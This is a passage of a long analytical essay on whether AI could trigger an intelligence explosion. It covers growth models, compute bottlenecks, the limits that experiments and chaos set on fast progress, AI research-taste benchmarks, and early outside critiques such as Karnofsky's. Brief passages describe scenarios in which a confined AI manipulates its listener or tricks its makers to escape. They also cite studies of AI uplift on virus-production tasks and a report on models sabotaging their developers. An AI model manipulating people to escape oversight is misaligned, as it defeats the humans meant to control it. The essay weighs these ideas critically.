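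The ceiling rises steeply as substitution gets easier. The next table shows the ceiling for other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed equipment.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

It would be hard to tell 0.8 from 1 by observing the effect of ten times as much thinking, yet only 0.8 implies a ceiling. A ceiling of 512 would hardly reassure anyone who worries about AI. A critic therefore has to show both that a bottleneck exists and that research would reach it early.

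In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 conversation published in Asterisk magazine, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. They defined "explosive" as at least ten times the usual rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Assuming AI that could do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

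Clancy imagined that every invention requires a long list of tasks and that machines learn to do half of them instantly. The people who did those tasks can move to the other half, so the work takes half as long, which is a useful gain but not runaway growth. If machines take over another 1% of tasks each year while research gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady, much as it did in the twentieth century. Besiroglu replied that AI could take over many tasks in quick succession, because companies can buy computing power much faster than a population can grow. He thought output could rise to 10 to 100 times its level even if people still did a quarter of all tasks.

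A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps to compare Clancy's and Besiroglu's claims. With unlimited computing, research capacity can rise to at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI does half the tasks and there is no substitution between tasks, this gives Clancy's doubling. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives a factor of 4. If AI does three quarters of the tasks at that elasticity, the factor is 16, which fits the lower end of Besiroglu's range. With the same share of tasks, reaching a factor of 100 would take an elasticity of about 0.7. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on the elasticity, which neither of them had measured.

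The same paper warns against counting only how many tasks AI can do. If the software never became more efficient, the number of AI researchers would stay fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain even exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Forecasters adopt the models

People who worried about AI built the economists' objection into their forecasts. Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, reviewed growth theory in a 2021 report on whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. He thought the chance of this by 2100 was above 10%. He asked economists, including Benjamin Jones and Dietrich Vollrath, to review the report, and published their comments with his replies.

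Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled the transition to advanced AI. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks, the tasks humans still do slow overall progress, and each further improvement in hardware or software takes more research effort. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years and about a one in four chance that it would take less than one. Yudkowsky had expected the decisive jump to take weeks or hours, whereas Davidson's estimates left some time for warnings, though not much.

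In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that people who predicted catastrophe had not produced a formal model of it. He told them to submit their arguments to refereed journals, as climate scientists do. Cowen was right that no standard model covered the whole argument, from building AI to losing control of it. But formal models already existed for one important step, whether the returns to research allow runaway growth. Aghion and colleagues had published their chapter in 2019, and Davidson had applied such models to AI.

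Academic economists have since taken that step further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analysed several research fields that help one another. Better software speeds up work on chips, for example, and a richer economy pays for more research in both. Together, these loops can overcome diminishing returns even when no field could do so alone. In one simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on fitting the model to recent AI trends and extending them far beyond anything observed. The paper also addresses speed but not whether people would stay in control, so it meets only part of Cowen's demand.

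### Estimates for AI

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. The return was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other programs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, at the research group Forethought, used a central figure of about 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of more than three years' worth of progress in one year at about 60% if AIs took over all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but judges that it points towards a possible radical acceleration.

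*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these models to current AI. They collected estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, measured by the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. They assumed that research effort had been tripling every year. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives the following returns.

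| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the figure they used | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The figure for research effort is uncertain too. AI companies don't publish how much they spend on each kind of research, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

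AIs don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also had to ask how much each improvement in AI helps research. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, and with a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

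They estimated that each one-point gain in a model's score actually sped up work by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on programmers' speed. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback loop was real but too weak to keep accelerating by itself.

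That conclusion could easily be wrong. The staff were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues thought a fourfold gain was very likely too high, which would put the true effect further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they believed recent models had added more per point than earlier ones. With the highest return in the table, the threshold would also fall to about 7%, below the reported gain. Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

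### Could computing power hold AI research back?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so computing could act like the fixed equipment in the earlier example. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper and researchers became more expensive. If companies shift their spending sharply towards computers when prices change this way, computers and researchers are good substitutes.

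The first model counted total computing power and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computers. The second model counted the number of experiments that could be run at the scale of the largest current AI systems. Those systems had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

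An explosion requires λ + φ to exceed 1 if the elasticity is above 1, but φ alone to exceed 1 if the elasticity is below 1. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed team of human researchers would already be making ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and both of their estimates rest on rough data. The companies don't reveal how they divide their computers between experiments and final training runs, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. If the ratio had changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which model was right.

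The second model's assumption that some ideas work only at large scale seems right. But researchers can often learn from small experiments, and a better researcher wastes fewer of them. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, which is direct evidence that skill can replace some computing, but not of how much it can replace. A single gain like this is compatible with an elasticity above or below 1.

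### Each round takes time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, although AI companies improve their models in rounds. In the first worked case, the fortieth doubling would take about 24 days and the hundredth about nine hours. Ord argues that such equations stop describing anything real when doublings become this short. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

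Growth could still be faster than exponential. A system might, for example, improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord shows that such growth need not continue towards infinity, though it does in many economists' models. He expects growth to speed up as AIs replace slower human work, then settle at a much higher but steady rate once the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

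This rules out literally infinite growth, which hardly anyone expected, but most of the danger remains. Ord lists several ways a finite burst of progress could be extremely dangerous. Society would have less time to learn from the problems of each model, safety research could fall behind, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a much larger lead.

### The wider economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of the whole economy to American data since 1950. In their historical analysis, growth came mainly from handing more tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people do. They estimated that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when machines took over each task, a step they called heroic.

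In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, most of the acceleration comes at the end, when machines take over the last tasks that were limiting growth. Jones and Tonetti described their numbers as preliminary. The gap between the two scenarios comes from how fast AI takes over tasks, and history provides little guidance on that.

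Other growth economists put more weight on physical production than the singularitarians did. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek found that machines able to do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if AI didn't help with research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

AI could do harm even if economic growth stayed slow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI will improve rapidly at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while much of the economy changes slowly. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the weak links that delay the benefits could make the harms come sooner. Nearly all of an economy's essential tasks must improve before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break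 only one of them to do damage. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else would add little to growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

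## Can a superior intelligence do without slow experiments?

A superior intelligence could not do without slow experiments, although it might need far fewer of them than people do. Economists treat the supply of experiments as a possible bottleneck in AI research. Laboratory scientists object more broadly that somebody has to test ideas on the world, and that the tests take time however clever the tester is. Yudkowsky rebutted the extreme version of this objection, that greater intelligence brings almost no benefit. But neither he nor anyone else has shown that an AI could finish the experiments in days or weeks, as his fastest scenarios require.

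### Kelly's calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, was a writer rather than a scientist, but he stated the objection more clearly than most scientists have. He named the opposing belief in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He quoted a singularitarian scenario, much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours and has the proteins for its first nanodevice two days later. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

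He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the research doesn't contain enough data. Collecting more takes what he called calendar time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Fast simulations don't remove the problem, because someone has to check them against the slow processes they imitate.

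Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so he disagreed with the singularitarians only about how much. Suppose a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments and the rest thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the project if thinking becomes 1,000 times faster |
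|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

The table assumes that a better thinker runs the same experiments as before. If it needs only fewer or shorter ones, the waiting time also falls, and the project speeds up by more than the table shows.

### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the AI programming tool Keras, went further than Kelly in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence works only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive a few days, he wrote, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and he expected the same of a superhuman AI. He thought most human problem-solving ability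 lies in books, computers and institutions. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguished "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools.

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that Einstein's brain was neither a hundred times larger nor ten thousand times faster than anyone else's, so differences between people reveal little about minds that differ from ours by that much. The larger difference between humans and chimpanzees has allowed people to build rockets and walk on the Moon, which even the cleverest chimpanzee can't do.

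Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered that the real world presents only orderly problems. If a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of another head at (150 + 1)/(225 + 2), or about two thirds. The rule would be useless if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, but it predicts real coin flips well, whatever the coin's bias.

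Yudkowsky agreed that any learner needs some experience, but denied that it must be a lot. An AI might need three days to master an octopus's body, where Chollet's argument seemed to require decades. This is a sound answer to Chollet, but it doesn't settle how much experience is needed, which titotal and Kokotajlo also could not agree on when they argued about nanofactories. Yudkowsky's main example, AlphaGo Zero, doesn't help much. It could master Go in three days of playing itself because the rules describe the game completely, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell.

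Chollet's boldest claim was that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would then progress perhaps 50 times as fast, which in the table above corresponds to spending about 2% of the time waiting. His guess doesn't contradict Kelly, because it leaves out laboratory science.

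### How much a falling apple reveals

Chollet later wrote a post comparing intelligence to the roundness of a ball. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding, and that efficiency has a limit, just as a ball can only get so round. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, and takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the limit.

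Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code at one bit a second. After about six weeks the bits make up a single picture, and the next one arrives ten years later. Scientists work out the physics of another universe from a few such pictures. They conclude that they are living in a simulation run by slow and not very intelligent aliens, for whom the whole episode takes three days, and they escape by tricking one of the aliens into mixing vials of protein.

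Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. In theory, one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 ideal bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a billion. But Yudkowsky added that a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

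titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) shows how much that condition matters. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds because of their mutual attraction. titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but a webcam could see neither, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun. titotal had also set readers a trap, because both of the post's pictures, an apple and some grass, came from animation software that contained neither theory of gravity.

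Several commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that he had claimed only that the AI would *consider* general relativity. One of them argued that a mind that had explored enough mathematics might find Einstein's equations as natural as Newton's. This narrower reading of Yudkowsky's claim is fair, but it makes the claim much less useful to an engineer, who has to know which theory is true.

Some machines have discovered physical laws from modest amounts of data. In 2009 a program at Cornell University worked out laws of motion for swinging pendulums from recordings of their movements. In the LessWrong discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter cited such results as a reason to give more credence to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. But a pendulum's law is short, and every swing provides evidence for it.

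Even a mind that knew all of physics would have to observe a particular living thing to learn its details, because evolution could have produced countless others. The human genome, for example, has about 3 billion letters, which take up about 5 billion bits even with the best compression, so the mind would have to observe roughly that many bits to learn it. A sequencing machine can supply them quickly, but other facts take much longer to observe, such as whether a drug causes cancer ten years later.

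An AI could also learn more from past experiments than people have. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story do this when they read the aliens' physics papers. AlphaFold is a real example that supports both sides, since it found patterns that biologists had missed but needed decades of their laboratory results to do so.

### Calculating instead of testing

A mind that already knows the laws of physics might try to calculate what a molecule will do instead of making it. The equations of quantum mechanics give the answer in principle. One exact method is to choose a set of orbitals, the regions electrons can occupy, and consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. With *M* orbitals and *N* electrons, half of each spin, the number of arrangements is the square of the number of ways to choose *N*/2 orbitals from *M*. The table uses the smallest standard set of orbitals, which is too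 crude for accurate chemistry.

| Molecule | Atoms | Electrons | Orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 10 | 7 | 441 |
| Propane | 11 | 26 | 23 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Benzene | 12 | 42 | 36 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Naphthalene, the chemical in mothballs | 18 | 68 | 58 | 1.6 × 10³² |

An enzyme has thousands of atoms, so no conventional computer will ever handle one this way, however intelligent its programmer.

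Chemists seldom need exact answers, though. Most of the arrangements contribute almost nothing. A popular shortcut called density functional theory tracks only how densely the electrons fill each region of space, and its usual form takes about eight times as long when the molecule doubles in size. But nobody knows the exact formula for one of the theory's terms. The approximate formulas work well for some materials and badly for others, and chemists often find out which by experiment.

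In 2025 Meta and its partners released a collection of more than 100 million such calculations. Machine-learning models trained on this kind of data can predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, but they also reproduce its errors. They are mainly used to discard poor candidates quickly, so fewer need testing.

Chaos is another limit. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even perfect knowledge of the laws doesn't allow long forecasts. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, gives the example of a ball bouncing without friction between three round posts of radius *R*, at least a distance *L* apart. Because the posts are curved, a small error in where the ball hits changes the angle at which it leaves, and the error grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R* before the next bounce. For posts of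 radius 2 centimetres set 5 centimetres apart, that factor is at least 5. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown at least 5¹² times, to 2.4 centimetres or more, which is enough to make the ball miss a post entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting the ball's path much further than this.

Better instruments do little to extend predictions of a chaotic system. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about nine more. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) gave the familiar example of weather, where simulations become useless after about ten days. They noted that a forecaster can often still predict a chaotic system's averages. Learned models can also improve forecasts within the limit. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast,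 trained on four decades of weather records, produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of measures.

Limits on prediction count most heavily against elaborate plots. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a confined AI makes one remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow. Such a plan requires predicting people exactly over a long period, and Heninger and Johnson thought some human behaviour was probably unpredictable in principle.

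But a planner can often avoid depending on such predictions. A commenter on LessWrong, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, replied that a capable AI would choose plans that don't require them. Heninger had noticed that expert pinball players do this too, by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps where they can predict its path. So his calculation shows a limit on how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path, but we can infer much less from it about how high the player can score.

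### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how far good judgment can replace experiments in AI research. A separate AI wrote and ran the code for every experiment, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. The human experts worked under the same conditions after spending 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their topic. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

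Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match what that expert achieved in 40. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's work cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's attempt. This is strong evidence against Chollet's view that brains were never a bottleneck in designing AI.

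The result is also evidence that experiments still matter, since the model needed nearly half as many hours of experiments as the expert did. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, which most laboratory sciences lack. The leading models' efficiency in reaching a given result has been doubling every three months, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

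AI models also seem weaker at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

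In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose what to do next. The models' broad directions matched what researchers published in 2026, but their specific methods fell far short. Agreement with people is an imperfect standard, because it penalises a good idea that nobody else has had.

Judgment of this kind may depend on experiments. The LessWrong post *Research is exploration* argues that researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, directly or through books and colleagues, and that it goes out of date as a field moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, an AI would have to keep testing to maintain good judgment.

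### At the laboratory bench

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is also different from being able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

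The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, and they sometimes gave participants incorrect DNA sequences.

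Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Kelly's view that intelligence alone doesn't get the work done.

Robots can do much of the manual work in experiments. In 2009 British researchers reported that Adam, a robot scientist, had proposed which yeast genes code for certain enzymes and tested its own hypotheses. In 2023 researchers reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. People still had to check what the robots had made. A group of chemists re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software's analysis of the measurements was wrong.

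A more convincing result came in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous best method. But the work took months, even though each reaction takes only hours, because the model used the results of each round to design the next.

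More robots would let an AI test more mixtures in each round but would not shorten the rounds. Studies of whole organisms are much slower. A trial of whether a drug slows ageing over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers know an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. They usually need long trials to establish that the sign is reliable.

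## What happened when outsiders were asked to judge the arguments?

Outside reviewers seldom changed what proponents believed about the danger of AI. A few got frank admissions or got a document rewritten. The earliest reviewers achieved little, because they either had no agreed statement of the argument to examine or gave no reasons that anyone could answer.

### Scepticism without a target

IEEE Spectrum ran a special issue on the singularity in June 2008. The contributors included Jones, who wrote on nanotechnology, Hanson, Vinge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. The editors titled their introduction "Waiting for the Rapture", and many of the sceptics criticised Kurzweil's hopes for immortality and uploaded minds. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, expected that the singularity would never happen. But each contributor criticised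 a different version of the idea, and several pages discussed whether a machine could be conscious, which is irrelevant to Omohundro's argument about a chess robot. Apart from the exchange with Freitas and Merkle about nanotechnology, the issue seems not to have changed the singularitarians' case.

That year Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. After months of email and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

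Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel had reviewed earlier writing, but the report names only Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov, and treats the worry as one that lay people had picked up from books and films. The panel wanted to tell the public why scientists felt comfortable, but it never published those reasons, so proponents had no stated reasons to rebut. Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, reprinted the findings in a book on the singularity, still in interim form.

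Some panelists asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and the panel as a whole favoured work on verifying how complex systems behave. Those requests had more effect on AI researchers than on singularitarians. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a new long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panelists had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds about five years later, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

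### Chalmers and Kruel

The philosopher David Chalmers gave critics a clearer argument to examine in 2010, in a long article in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He argued that there will be AI as intelligent as people, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than people, and that this will lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice. At each step, he assumed that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, would get in the way. The last step also depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If the gains shrink too fast, the process dies out, as Yudkowsky's chain reaction does when *k* is below 1.

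The journal published 26 commentaries, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. The commentators included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as well as Kurzweil, Bostrom and Hanson. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, arguing that a society living entirely inside ever faster computers might notice nothing unusual. Many of the others developed their own ideas. Chalmers concentrated on the commentaries that engaged with his argument, and he kept his conclusion. None of the participants had data on whether the gains would shrink, a gap that Thorstad later criticised. Chalmers was only partly an outsider, since he had spoken at the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2009.

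In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member and by then one of the site's most persistent critics, emailed AI researchers a short list of questions, such as when they expected human-level AI and how likely it was to cause human extinction if people built it badly. AI Impacts later counted 37 interviewees. Among those who gave full sets of dates, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2035, which now looks like good judgment. Most interviewees found extinction implausible. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the best-known exception. He called AI his number one risk for the century and guessed that the chance of extinction was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

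The answers were short, and many of the researchers had clearly not studied the Institute's argument before replying. Readers can therefore learn a lot from Kruel's interviews about what AI researchers assumed in 2011, but little about whether the argument would have survived a careful reading. Forecasters later used the dates the researchers gave, and Kruel later commented on a draft of a much more thorough critique.

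### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of GiveWell, published that critique in May 2012. He had no research background in AI, so he was not strictly an outside critic, but donors kept asking GiveWell whether they should support the Institute. He had earlier called it a shame, on GiveWell's blog, that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised donors not to give to the Institute. He argued first that a supposedly "Friendly" superintelligence would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked its design. His reasons were that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results, and that the Institute itself said a small mistake would be fatal.

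Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool explains the calculation to its user, while the agent carries out the action. He wrote that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so a very intelligent tool ought to be the default picture of advanced AI. Such a tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that Omohundro and the Institute had both assumed an agent from the start.

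Yudkowsky replied in June that a program can score routes easily because people understand that a good route is short and quick. A plan to cure a disease, however, would have countless consequences, and a tool that summarised it would have to pick out the ones its users cared about. If it picked badly, they might approve a plan that killed them. He added that hardly anyone else had proposed Karnofsky's idea, so it was unfair to expect the Institute to have answered it already. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, followed in July with a longer response on the Institute as a whole.

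Yudkowsky's point about summaries is sound, but it shows only that a tool can be dangerous, not that it is as dangerous as an agent. Bostrom took the objection seriously enough to discuss tools at length in *Superintelligence*, where he warned that a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined. In one experiment, a program evolving a circuit to produce a regular signal produced one that worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers.

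Later events partly contradicted both sides. The first widely used language models only answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected and Yudkowsky did not. Companies then turned them into agents by having programs carry out the actions the models proposed. Karnofsky was right that proposing actions and carrying them out can be separated, but the separation offered little protection because customers would pay for systems that did both. He had considered that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, and answered that such people would ignore the Institute's theories anyway.

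### What the Institute admitted

Karnofsky also judged the Institute as a charity. He thought that such important claims, if the Institute argued them well, should have won better endorsements. Its supporters cited Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a wealthy investor, but he could find no statement from either that agreed with its specific views. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had cited a remark by Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, but Karnofsky still wanted more. He also saw no evidence that the Institute's supporters were unusually rational, as many of them believed, and he suspected that this belief led them to attribute disagreement to other people's poor reasoning.

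Then there was the money. A thief had taken $118,803, more than a fifth of the Institute's budget for 2009.

Karnofsky had sent Muehlhauser a draft, and before it was published Muehlhauser conceded that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in writing. In a comment under the post, he wrote that until September 2011 the Institute had no strategic plan or working donor database, had published very little peer-reviewed research, and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody at the Institute had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the remedies were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky admitted he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

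These admissions are unusually candid, but Karnofsky's post can't have caused most of the improvements. Muehlhauser had started them months earlier, and another employee had begun tightening the finances in 2010. Karnofsky had raised several of the same complaints with the Institute in 2011, which may have helped. The Institute's later change of direction is easier to connect with the post, in which Karnofsky objected that the staff spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. By October 2013, when he questioned MIRI's leaders in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, they were organising mathematical workshops, and Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems.

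Karnofsky changed his mind too. In a September 2016 essay, he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern but weren't bothering to state them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. After getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Bostrom's book, he concluded that they had no such reasons. This seriously qualifies his complaint about endorsements, because an expert's silence is evidence against an argument only if the expert has examined it, and Kruel's interviews and the AAAI report both suggest that few had.

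In 2012 he also thought there was more than a 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or nonsensical. Thirteen years later he was working at Anthropic, where he helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), about whether the company's models might act against people's interests on their own.

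### Five papers and a grant

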